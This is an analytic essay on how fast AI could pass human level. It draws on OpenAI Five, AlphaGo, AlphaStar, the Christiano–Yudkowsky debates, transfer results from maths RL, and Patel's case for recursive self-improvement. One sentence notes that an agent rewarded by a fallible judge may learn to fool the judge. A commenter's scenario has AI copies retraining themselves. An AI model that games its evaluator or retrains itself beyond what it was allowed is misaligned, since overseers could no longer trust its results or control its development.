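The conversion so far counts only compute. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for the full team version of Dota 2, also gives some idea of how much time people spend on design. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes a single training run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

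During those ten months the engineers kept changing the system. They revised the network and the rewards, added parts of the game they had left out at first, and adapted to new versions of Dota 2. Restarting training after each change would have been far too expensive, so they used a technique they call surgery, in which they converted the old network into one that fitted the new design and played about equally well, then continued training. They did this more than 20 times, once only eight days before the match with OG.

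OpenAI Five's rating curve therefore reflects both learning and redesign. It also understates how well the early versions played, because Berner and colleagues rated every version under the final rules, which the early ones had never trained on. They think this mismatch contributed to a bend late in the curve, around the time of a major game update.

After the match, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final design. They say it took two months, although the start and end dates they give are less than four weeks apart. Rerun used about a fifth of the original's compute and won more than 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five, an Elo lead of over 670 points. Rerun was still improving when they stopped training it.

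Rerun took two months to get from random play to beyond the world champions. OpenAI could not have started with Rerun, because its design came out of what the engineers had learned in the previous ten months, which its learning curve leaves out. In this case, development took about five times as long as a clean run with the finished method.

Rerun also shows that counting only compute can mislead. It was trained with a fifth as much compute as the original, so on compute alone it should have been weaker, but it was much stronger. Some of the difference may be due to damage from surgery, since Berner and colleagues found that the original levelled off below what training from scratch could achieve. Still, once a good design exists, the next system can improve much faster than the growth in compute would lead us to expect.

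### When there is compute to spare

The slow timeline assumes that a field already uses about as much compute as it can get. But researchers might first try a new method in a small run when they could afford one a hundred times larger. They could then scale up without waiting for better chips or new data centres. If strength rises with compute as it does in Hex, the next run could finish 1,000 points ahead of the first, after a few days of training plus the time needed to prepare it. Progress between systems would then be nearly as fast as progress within a run.

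This is the strongest objection to converting days into years, and it is correct under some conditions. If human level falls in the middle of that larger run, the developer goes from a system well below human level to one well above it, with no finished system in between to study. A forecaster needs to know the headroom H, which is the largest affordable run divided by the largest run that has used the method. Gains that need up to H times the compute can come almost at once. A gain that needs K times the compute, where K is greater than H, takes a further log(K/H) / log g years. With a headroom of 100, a gain that needs a thousandfold increase would take one large run and then another 1.4 years.

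Reasoning models are a recent case. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to predict text, then use RL to train it to work through problems. At first this second stage was small. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for its model R1-Zero, 3.75% of the compute it used for the first stage. Ten times as much RL would have raised total compute by about a third. OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between two successive reasoning models, o1 and o3.

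According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, reasoning training in 2025 typically took 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations, while the largest complete training runs took more than 10²⁶. Developers therefore had room for at least a hundredfold increase and perhaps a thousandfold. If compute grew tenfold every three to five months, a hundredfold increase would take six to ten months, compared with almost three years at the ordinary rate. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* predicted that the rapid growth would last perhaps a year before slowing to the general rate, which it then estimated at about fourfold a year.

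So developers scaled this method several times faster than the field usually scales, but over months rather than days. They didn't go straight to the largest run they could afford, and they may have had good reasons, since Khatri and colleagues found that some RL methods became unstable after a few thousand GPU-hours.

A language model's RL curve also leaves out much of the difference between that model and its successor. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a model's success after a given amount of RL depended strongly on how well it had learned to predict text beforehand. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a larger model outperformed a smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. A developer with a better starting model can therefore beat the old curve without extra RL compute, but training that starting model takes far more compute than the RL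 curve shows.

A sudden jump also requires someone willing to pay for the spare compute. Jones made the case for such a jump in a July 2020 LessWrong post, *Are we in an AI overhang?* ("overhang" is a common name for this kind of headroom). GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in compute, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together were spending very roughly $100 billion a year on research and equipment. Jones thought GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger within months. Nine months later, no one had announced a run close to that size. Jones still believed the money was there, but admitted that the people who controlled it were much harder to convince than he had thought.

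A large enough shock might convince them faster today, and there is still compute to redirect. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the leading laboratories can grow faster than the world's total supply because others hold much of that supply. As the laboratories' share rises, their growth will depend more on how fast manufacturers can make chips. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is increasing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the largest runs grew only that fast, a hundredfold increase would take about five years.

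Adding machines doesn't shorten a run in proportion, either. Berner and colleagues found that processing eight times as much data in each update, which takes about eight times the hardware, made early training only about 2.5 times faster. A developer with a hundred times the compute might therefore need a longer run than the small one that first showed the method worked.

A developer can also use spare compute to run a finished system for longer on each decision. In Hex, Jones found that about 15 times as much search before each move could make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. An agent on the steep part of the frontier could therefore gain around 500 points as soon as its owner gave it the extra machines, which would otherwise take 1.4 years of growth in training runs. However, the agent would need the extra compute on every move, and each of Jones's agents eventually stopped gaining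 much from more search.

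## How fast successive game-playing systems passed human players

If training compute determines the pace of progress, successive systems should take years to make gains that a single agent makes in days. Game programs go back to the 1950s, so there is a long record to check this against. In October 2020, AI Impacts published estimates of how long the best available program took to go from human beginner level to roughly the level of the best human in each of five tasks.

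| Task | Beginner level | Best human level | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| English draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years, at least 33 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 years |
| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

Four of the five took decades, but the dates are softer than they look in a table.

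### Where the clock starts and stops

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures a span of 49 years, from 1957 to 2006. The start date comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec that puts a machine at about 800 Elo, a beginner's rating, in 1957. Moravec doesn't appear to have given a source. In 2006, the program Rybka reached 2,902, while the top human, Garry Kasparov, stood at 2,851. IBM's Deep Blue famously beat Kasparov in 1997. Using that date would shorten the span to 40 years, but winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating.

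Chess is also the best place to see what happened after programs passed the best humans, and chess programs did not start improving faster. The top program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list had 1,631 points in 1984, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. The record rose by about 58 points a year from then until the program Rybka, and by about 47 a year from Rybka to July 2020, when the best program had 3,558.

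The draughts dates are less certain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) measures the crossing from a program that Arthur Samuel showed on television in 1956 to Chinook in 1994. Chinook never won a match against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who withdrew with pancreatic cancer after they had drawn six games.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about early programs and infers when programs finished crossing the human range. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in May 2017, but this was again only one match. DeepMind's October version won 89 of 100 games against the May version, so if the May version could win even 11% of its games against Ke, the October version should have been able to win more than half.

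The choice of starting level matters more than any of this. A Go beginner has just learned the rules. If the human range started instead at the level an ordinary adult could reach with years of practice, perhaps ten handicap stones below the best professionals, programs would take ten years to cross it instead of thirty, because they were gaining about one stone a year. (A handicap stone is an extra stone the weaker player places before the game.)

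Programs crossed the human range on ImageNet quickly, probably because the "beginners" they were compared with had been recognising objects all their lives. In this test, a person or program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) sets the beginner level using the scores of five people. Their median was 81%, which the neural network AlexNet beat in 2012 with 85%. The "best human" is a single trained annotator who got 5.1% of 1,500 images wrong. A network got 4.5% wrong in 2015, a difference of about one standard error. Even measured from the worst of the five beginners, who scored 74%, the crossing took less than five years, since the best program of 2010 scored only 72%.

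Yudkowsky has argued that the gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a person, so AI should cross the human range almost at once. In *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander tries to reconcile this with the decades that chess programs took. He suggests that a program may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its overall performance stays within the human range for a long time. He also suggests that people may differ more than Yudkowsky supposes. But takeoff in Ngo's sense begins at human level, so we can learn little about it from the years that programs spent between beginner and competent amateur. The last stretch of the human range is more relevant, and in some games programs crossed it much faster.

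### Did AlphaStar pass the best humans?

The end point of the StarCraft entry is disputed, and the start point is almost as uncertain. Korzekwa (2020) dates the beginner level to 1998, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The original game came out that year, but AlphaStar played the sequel, StarCraft II, released in 2010. DeepMind and the game's maker announced their joint project in November 2016, and in December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. Measured from the announcement, the final stage took about two years.

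Many players thought the matches were unfair. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) counted the commands in the recordings. AlphaStar averaged 180 a minute in the second game against MaNa, who averaged 270, but AlphaStar saved its fastest bursts for battles. MaNa's came early in the game and consisted mostly of switching between groups of units without giving them orders. In every game it won against MaNa, AlphaStar fought for at least one five-second spell at nearly 500 commands a minute or more, with perfect accuracy. Korzekwa found no human who clearly managed that in combat, and one professional won a tournament game with a combat peak of only 215.

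AlphaStar could also see the whole map at once, while human players have to move a camera. When DeepMind trained a version with a camera, MaNa beat it, although that version had only half as much training.

A later version of AlphaStar saw the map through the game's camera and could take at most 22 actions every five seconds. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that this version ranked above 99.8% of active players. Professionals belong to the remaining 0.2%, so the ranking doesn't show whether AlphaStar had passed them. Korzekwa judged the constrained agents "capable, but not superhuman" from recordings that players had posted, and doubted that they would be favourites in a rematch with TLO. But the AI researcher Jon Dodge, quoted in Scientific American, considered AlphaStar essentially superhuman and had not expected that for another couple of years.

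I would say that AI reached a high professional level at StarCraft around 2018, partly through its speed of play, but not that it passed the best players that year.

AlphaStar also shows how poorly progress within a training run predicts when a system will pass the best human players. The agents that beat MaNa had trained for up to a week longer than the agents that beat TLO, and won 94% of games against those earlier agents, a lead of nearly 500 Elo points. Ten months later, DeepMind still had not clearly beaten the best human players under conditions comparable to theirs.

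### How far ahead of its time was AlphaGo?

Yudkowsky's argument from the two-year figure is harder to rebut than an argument from AlphaGo Zero's three-day curve, because it compares successive systems rather than following one system through training. Until October 2015, no program had beaten a professional at Go without a handicap. By October 2017, DeepMind had a program that no human had a realistic chance of beating.

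In September 2021, Christiano, Yudkowsky and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra discussed how big a jump AlphaGo was. Christiano said that Go programs had gained about one handicap stone a year from 1980 to 2015. The first AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best program of 2012, which was roughly in line with that trend. DeepMind's best later program gained about eight more stones. Christiano attributed some of this gain to extra compute and estimated that the program was about five years ahead of its nearest competition.

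Yudkowsky objected to measuring the jump in stones. He thought Elo was the obvious measure, and that someone who switched to stones afterwards may have been looking for a scale on which the jump disappears. Christiano replied that he was using "stone" to mean a fixed 230 Elo points, and that the graph of the earlier trend predated AlphaGo. But when he recalculated in Elo, the jump got bigger. At 200 points a year, a lead of 3,200 points over the 2012 program was 16 years of progress made in five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for faster hardware during play, and some more because self-play tends to exaggerate rating gaps, but his best guess was still about ten years.

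Combining his figures with DeepMind's ratings shows when the lead appeared. (Christiano calls the strongest program AlphaZero, but his figures match AlphaGo Zero.)

| Level | Elo rating | Old trend reaches it | Actual date | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best program of 2012 | about 1,985 | 2012 | 2012 | 0 |
| First AlphaGo | 3,144 | about 2018 | October 2015 | about 2 |
| Ke Jie, best human | about 3,700 | about 2020 | by May 2017 | about 3–4 |
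| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | about 2028 | October 2017 | about 10 |

Ke's rating comes from a different list, so that row is the least certain. Still, it is fairly clear that programs passed the best human a few years early and kept improving, and that most of their lead came after the first AlphaGo.

By AI Impacts' measure, ten years is where a moderate discontinuity begins. AlphaGo Zero sits right on the line, and a modest change to the earlier trend would move it to either side. In 2011, for example, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in about four years, which was only a year too early. On that line, AlphaGo was late. (Progress then slowed for a few years, so someone repeating the exercise in 2014 would probably have chosen a later date.)

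### What paid for the jump

Christiano thinks the jump was possible because so few people had been trying. Small teams built the earlier Go programs, and AlphaGo involved far more engineering than any of them. DeepMind could also spend much more on compute. OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew about tenfold a year in this period, mainly because researchers worked out how to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

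A rough estimate suggests that neither compute nor design alone was responsible for the 2,041 Elo points gained in the two years from the first AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero. If Go were as responsive to compute as Hex, two tenfold increases in compute would add about 1,000 points. The two changes to the network's design that Silver and colleagues tested added about 600 each. Together these come to slightly more than the whole gain, but we shouldn't trust the close match, because nobody has measured the equivalent of the Hex figure for Go, and DeepMind tested the designs on a fixed set of games.

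Christiano argues more broadly that jumps like this become rarer as a technology becomes important. A neglected field can leap when a rich company takes an interest in it, but there is less room for that in a field that already attracts tens of billions of dollars. He challenged Yudkowsky to name technologies other than nuclear weapons whose impact was as discontinuous as the one Yudkowsky expects from AI. Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, and Christiano answered that aeroplanes had to become much better before they mattered, by which time they were an industry. Yudkowsky's main reply was that he expects general AI to be unlike earlier technologies, which is why it worries him more than they do.

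In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, Yudkowsky observes that AlphaGo contained very little that was new and yet "broke trends on Go performance". Most of the ingredients had existed for years without producing a gradual rise in Go ratings. I think this is a good argument against expecting every measure to rise smoothly just because the underlying technology does. Issawiki also asks whether there was a jump inside DeepMind as well, which public ratings can't show. If the company tried and discarded a series of weaker designs, its internal record would look smoother than the published one.

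Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views were closer than they sounded. Yudkowsky had said that AI might take a couple of years to go from below human level to above it if the process resembled scaling up AlphaGo, or two hours if it happened in the middle of rapid self-improvement. Christiano expects it to take about a couple of years. They disagree about how much time will pass between the first AI that could make this change in two years and the first that could make it in two hours. The history of Go provides no evidence about that, because no Go program improved itself in this sense.

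AI Impacts considers a related claim, that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in one system's ability to play several games. It hadn't investigated whether this was true, and questioned whether anyone had put much effort into that measure before. AI Impacts would more strongly expect discontinuities near general AI if there were a confirmed jump on a measure that researchers had been trying hard to improve. Go ratings come closer to being such a measure, though Christiano would dispute how hard anyone had tried to improve them.

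### Needing less practice

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) uses learning curves to find a trend across systems, both for Atari video games and for simulated robots. It fixes a score, such as the one DeepMind's DQN agent reached on Atari in 2015, and uses the learning curves in later papers to find how many frames of play each new agent needed to match it. Plotting the lowest number of frames so far against publication date shows how quickly researchers reduced the practice required.

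On Atari, the amount of practice agents needed to reach a given score halved every 10 to 18 months, depending on the score. For simulated robots, it halved every 5 to 24 months when the agent received exact positions and speeds, and every 4 to 9 months when it had to work from images. The practice needed to match DQN's score on Atari halved every 11 months, a rate that gives a tenfold reduction in about three years.

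Progress almost stopped in 2016, then resumed in 2017 when researchers began training agents to predict the whole range of possible future scores instead of just the average. In the setting where agents get very little play, later researchers cut the practice a 2017 agent needed more than tenfold just by retuning it. Dorner couldn't retune the oldest agents in the same way, so the trend may partly reflect growing interest in efficiency. The trend also can't continue for long. On one simulated walking task, it implies that an agent would learn from a single frame within six and a half years.

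The best scores rose faster than efficiency because developers also gave their agents more practice. Between 2015 and 2020, the most practice an agent got per Atari game grew from 200 million frames (39 days of continuous play) to 90 billion (48 years). Dorner gives the shorter time as "38.6 hours", but 200 million frames at 60 frames a second take 38.6 days. The best median score doubled about every 12 months, compared with every 23 months for agents limited to 200 million frames, so extra practice accounts for roughly half the progress.

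### EfficientZero

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky debated whether EfficientZero, a descendant of AlphaZero, was a jump in this kind of efficiency. It learned Atari games from about two hours of play each, and its typical score was nearly three times the previous best. Yudkowsky suggested that this might falsify Christiano's view. He also pointed out that a ratio of scores is a poor measure, and that a better one is how much more practice the previous best agent would need to catch up. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that an efficient version of MuZero, an earlier DeepMind agent, would need about four times as much.

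Christiano thought the true factor was probably higher, but still didn't find the result very surprising. MuZero had not been designed to learn from so little practice, and a small academic group had already beaten it with a method called SPR, which learns by predicting what will happen next in the game. EfficientZero combined a better version of that prediction with MuZero's tree search. Christiano guessed that the field had improved fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so another fourfold gain was not far from the recent pace.

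His guesses put the earlier rate at eightfold in two years, or one and a half doublings a year. At that rate, a fourfold gain is about 16 months of progress, and even a tenfold gain is only a little over two years' worth. EfficientZero's gain was large even for a fast-moving field, but well short of AlphaGo Zero's ten years of progress.

Yudkowsky said that if Christiano could excuse the result because few people had worked on the problem, then the line of research that leads to general AI might also be neglected, and might jump for the same reason. Ngo added that DeepMind evidently did care about Atari, since it had put a good deal of work into it. Christiano accepted that his view depends on general AI coming out of a crowded field, with more work behind it than language models had in 2021. He said he would be really surprised if, for instance, the EfficientZero paper turned out to be a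 crucial ingredient in making RL work for robots.

Since then, developers have pursued more general AI mainly through language models and have spent heavily on them, much as Christiano expected. Reasoning models fit his picture less well, because developers scaled up their RL several times faster than the field as a whole. Spending more on game-playing agents still produces large jumps in performance, as it did for Zheng and colleagues in Craftax.

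### Few cases to count

The record suggests that systems tended to approach human level slowly, and that some then covered the last stretch quickly. The last stretch was fast in Go, and in StarCraft if AlphaStar counts, but not in chess. The draughts record is too thin to tell. Progress on ImageNet was fast throughout.

Five tasks are too few to give a good estimate of how often the last stretch is fast. If we count three of them (Go, StarCraft and ImageNet) as fast, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 15% to 95%, even if the five were a random sample of tasks. They aren't a random sample, since people remember the tasks on which AI caught up, and DeepMind built the systems for both of the fast games. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists only one further task, detecting diabetic eye disease.

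AI Impacts looked beyond AI and found ten events in the history of technology that were each worth more than a century of earlier progress on some measure, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. These cases have a similar problem because, according to *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the researchers drew partly on a list of technologies that other people had already described as discontinuous. The same project description identifies recent Go programs, adjusted for hardware, as a particularly important case to check.

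## Whether gains on one task carry over to general ability

The records for Go, chess and StarCraft each describe progress at one game, but every definition of takeoff speed covers a wide range of tasks. Rapid learning on one task is evidence for a fast takeoff only if the gain spreads to other tasks, or if the same training would work about as quickly on them. AI agents learn unusually easily in games, so a forecaster can't assume the same training would work as quickly on other tasks.

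### What a game gives a learner

A program that plays Go against itself trains on the real game, so whatever it learns about winning applies to Go. A robot trained in simulation, however, learns from only an approximation of the world. Box surfing, for example, worked in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game but would be useless to a warehouse robot.

A game also has a free and exact test of success, because the rules determine who won. But somebody has to judge the quality of a legal brief or a business plan, which takes time and money. An agent rewarded by a fallible judge may also learn to fool the judge instead of doing the work well.

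The amount of practice needed also matters. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. Suppose an agent needed as many attempts at an office task that takes two hours and can't be sped up. One copy would need about 1,100 years, but 10,000 copies working at once could finish in six weeks. Extra copies help much less when results are slow to arrive. If it takes six months to find out whether a hiring decision was good, 10,000 copies can make 10,000 decisions at once, but they can learn from the results only twice a year.

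Game-playing agents usually start from scratch on each new game, as AlphaZero did, so their learning curves don't show a system becoming more capable from one game to the next.

If an agent's general ability were growing, its learning curve would change from one game to the next. It might start its tenth game at a higher level than its first because it could use something it already knew. Or it might start at the same level but improve faster because it had become better at learning. Researchers can look for both effects in language models, since the same model can attempt many tasks.

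### What practice in mathematics does to other skills

Cheng and colleagues used RL to train two language models, Qwen3-14B-Base (14 billion parameters) and Gemma-3-12B-IT (12 billion), on 48,000 mathematics problems. Each model made about 1.6 million attempts over 200 training steps. The researchers then compared each trained model's scores with the original's on 18 tests, 14 of them outside mathematics. Here are eight of the results, in percent.

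| Test | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
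| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

Outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight tests and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. The two models moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests, although they had practised on the same problems. Someone who knew only how the training had changed Qwen could have predicted the direction of Gemma's changes no better than by tossing a coin. (A few of the changes are under half a point and may be noise.)

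Some of the lower scores overstate how much ability the model lost. One ToolUse prompt asked for five facts about axolotls. The original Qwen made a single correct call to a software tool. The trained one made the same call, then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the call, which counted as a failure. Some gains may be just as superficial. Qwen's score on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, rose from 11.8% to 53.6%. It seems more likely that the model learned to give answers in a suitable form than that training on mathematics improved its reading comprehension.

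Other losses look like worse judgment. In one question, the background information dated *Arthur's Magazine* to the 1840s, and the model had to decide whether the claim that *First for Women* started earlier was false. The original Qwen correctly rejected the claim, but the trained one accepted it.

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixture with a model in which the system first picks a strategy and then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that worked in training more common. On a new problem, the shift carries over to the extent that the problem resembles the training problems. With one training problem and two strategies, A and B, the rule is

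new odds of A against B = old odds × (change in the odds during training)^c

where c measures the resemblance. Suppose the model starts by choosing A 20% of the time on every problem, and training raises this to 90% on the practice problem. The odds have gone from 1/4 to 9, a factor of 36. On a new problem with c = 0.5, they rise by the square root of 36, which is 6, so the model now chooses A 60% of the time. If A is the right strategy there, success rises from 20% to 60%. If B is right, it falls from 80% to 40%. The same training produces a gain or a loss depending on what the new task needs, and the rise in the mathematics score gives no hint of which it will be.

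The choice of practice problems affects which abilities improve. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's mathematics training, the model improved at programming and on all four mathematics tests. It scored 46.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 33.1% after training on mathematics alone. However, its scores for tool use and following instructions dropped further.

Given 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the original Qwen solved 90% of them and the trained version 83%, a difference of two problems out of 30. So although training doubled the success rate on a single attempt, it didn't widen the range of AIME problems Qwen could solve. On BoxNet, a puzzle outside the training set that the original model hardly ever got right, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. A steep curve can therefore mean that a model has become more reliable at things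 it could already do occasionally, and this can also happen on tasks it wasn't trained on.

These were fairly small models trained on one or two subjects, whereas the leading developers train much larger ones on many subjects together. The results show that a steep learning curve in one subject doesn't automatically lead to broad gains, though broad training could still produce them.

### A board game that models don't learn

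Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tests for the other sign of general ability, faster learning. The researchers chose Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness, because language models were unlikely to have practised it in training. One playthrough of the part they used takes a person two to four hours, and mastering it can take dozens. Each model received the rulebook, a database of the cards and a map, then played 10 or 30 times. The researchers told it to take notes, learn from its mistakes and maximise its score on the last fifth of the playthroughs.

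Over 30 playthroughs, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed almost no improvement. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, which are about a year older, but only because they started higher. Epoch AI found no sign that the newer models learned better during play.

The models' mistakes were fairly basic. Damage in this game, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and a player making random moves takes 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, which cut their days to about half the length of an expert's. They also experimented very little. Players build a new deck before each playthrough, and the best deck might score twice as much as the worst, so it makes sense to try many while the score doesn't count. Opus 4.8 tried only a fifth to a quarter as many decks as GPT-5.2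 or the older Opus 4.1.

With a strategy guide, the models achieved 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives. A later, more explicit guide helped more. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in working out the lessons, though the models were also poor at applying them.

One game is limited evidence. The expert score of 20 out of 21 comes from a single experienced player, the models' scores are noisy, and stronger models have come out since. The models' parameters also stayed fixed during play, so they could improve only by using their notes and the record of play. Epoch AI thinks a company could probably raise the scores by training a model on similar games. That would produce another steep learning curve on one kind of task, like the one AlphaGo Zero already showed.

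The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that most jobs depend on a kind of learning these models lack. He described a dinner where a biologist mentioned having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel answered that nobody will build a separate training pipeline for each laboratory's way of preparing slides and for each of the hundred other small judgments in the job. He argued that employers value people because people learn these things without a special training process.

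One commenter under that post suggested that a large group of AI copies could get round the problem by noticing which skill they were missing, building their own practice tasks and retraining. They might need 1,000 times as much experience as a person, but with tens of thousands of copies collecting it, they could still learn faster than people do. The commenter made an exception for winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. The same difficulty arises wherever results take months to arrive, because the copies can share experience but can't get the results sooner.

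### How separate skills add up

Suppose AI needs ten skills and learns them one after another over five years, with each rising steadily from nothing to full competence in half a year. Each skill has a steep learning curve, but the average of the ten climbs at a constant 20 percentage points a year.

Suppose a job requires all ten skills. After four and a half years, the average is 90%, but AI still can't do the job at all. Six months later it can do the job perfectly, even though the average kept rising at the same pace.

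Most jobs fall somewhere in between. The table shows the share of jobs AI could do if each job needed a random selection of the ten skills.

| Years | Jobs needing 1 skill | Jobs needing 3 | Jobs needing 5 | Jobs needing all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| 4 | 80% | 47% | 22% | 0% |
| 4.5 | 90% | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

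Davidson measures takeoff as the time AI takes to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them. If we treat these jobs as tasks of equal value, takeoff lasts four years when each job needs one skill, a little under two years when each needs three, about one year when each needs five, and less than six months when each needs all ten. The skills improve at the same rate in every case.

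People who expect a gradual takeoff often say that bottlenecks smooth out progress, because once AI masters one task, another becomes the limit. A sudden gain on one task would then make little difference overall. The example supports this for an economy in which different jobs need different skills, because AI becomes able to do them at different times. But if a job needs every skill, AI can't do the job until it masters the last one, and then it can do all of it. So if AI research needs nearly every skill, bottlenecks would delay its automation without making it gradual.

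People can make the jump less sudden by doing whatever AI can't yet do. If the ten skills take up equal parts of the working day, a person could do twice as much work when AI handles five of them, five times as much when it handles eight, and ten times as much when it handles nine. Output would then rise for several years before AI could do the work without people.

This assumes that the skills improve one after another. If they all depended on a single underlying ability, they might rise together, and the average would go from 0 to 100% in six months. The curve for any one skill would be equally steep in both cases, so a forecaster has to watch the other nine to tell the cases apart. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the other skills did not reliably improve with mathematics.

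Michaud, Liu and colleagues, in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), proposed that something like the staggered case explains why language models improve so smoothly with scale. In their model, a network's abilities come in separate pieces that it either has or lacks, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. Suppose the chance of needing the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant. The error that remains after a network has learned n skills is then roughly proportional to

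1/n^α

which is a smooth power law, although the network learned each skill in one jump.

With α = 1, a network that has learned the 10 most common skills still lacks the right skill about 5.8% of the time, and one that has learned 100 lacks it about 0.6% of the time. Learning the hundredth skill removes only about 1% of the remaining error. Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem made of many small puzzles, some much more common than others. Networks learned the individual puzzles abruptly while their total error fell smoothly. The evidence from real language models was more mixed, as performance improved suddenly with model size on some pieces of text and gradually on others.

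If this model is right, a smooth overall trend could give little warning about a job that depends on a rare skill. In the example with α = 1, the hundredth skill matters in about one prediction in 16,000. Learning it would hardly change the average, but it would make a job that needs that skill possible.

### Mathematics as a preview

By November 2026, Patel had changed his mind about how soon AI would surpass people. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition in 2024. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. About a month before the essay appeared, an AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Patel now expects AI to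 match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

The description of Dwarkesh Podcast's June episode, *Grant Sanderson* (2026), had already presented mathematics as a concrete picture of how AI will progress in other fields. The November argument is more specific, and it doesn't depend on skill at proofs carrying over to other jobs. Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is good at. A researcher tries many well-defined ideas, often borrowed from neighbouring fields, and a computer measures whether each one helped. AI could therefore soon match the best human researchers, and the systems it helped to build would be better at everything else.

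Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that AI has so far shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. But he thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model. A long list of random ideas could be very valuable there, even though a list of random conjectures would be worth little to a mathematician. His example is the transformer, which a friend who works in AI believes people could have invented two years earlier from existing ideas.

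In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees that today's systems are narrow. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, he says, but "it can't be my video editor". His argument depends instead on learning methods being general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. They first developed reasoning training on school mathematics and simple code, and reasoning models are now useful in many fields.

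AlphaZero's success at three games offers similar support. In each case, though, people had to find suitable data or practice tasks for every new use. Patel discusses a similar objection from Cindy Wu, that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat on. He replies that good measures already exist, such as the error in predicting unseen text, how long it takes to master a new video game, or whether an AI that has read nothing later than 1700 could work out general relativity. He also cites a study he commissioned of public training data from 2019 to 2026, in which better data explained more of the progress than better network designs. The data had improved mainly through filtering it and adding computer-generated text, and AI researchers can do both without expertise in any other subject.

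That answers part of the objection. Prediction error is easy to measure, but better prediction doesn't guarantee that a model can edit videos. Mastery of a new game is closer to general ability, but the Earthborne Rangers results show that being able to measure it doesn't mean knowing how to improve it.

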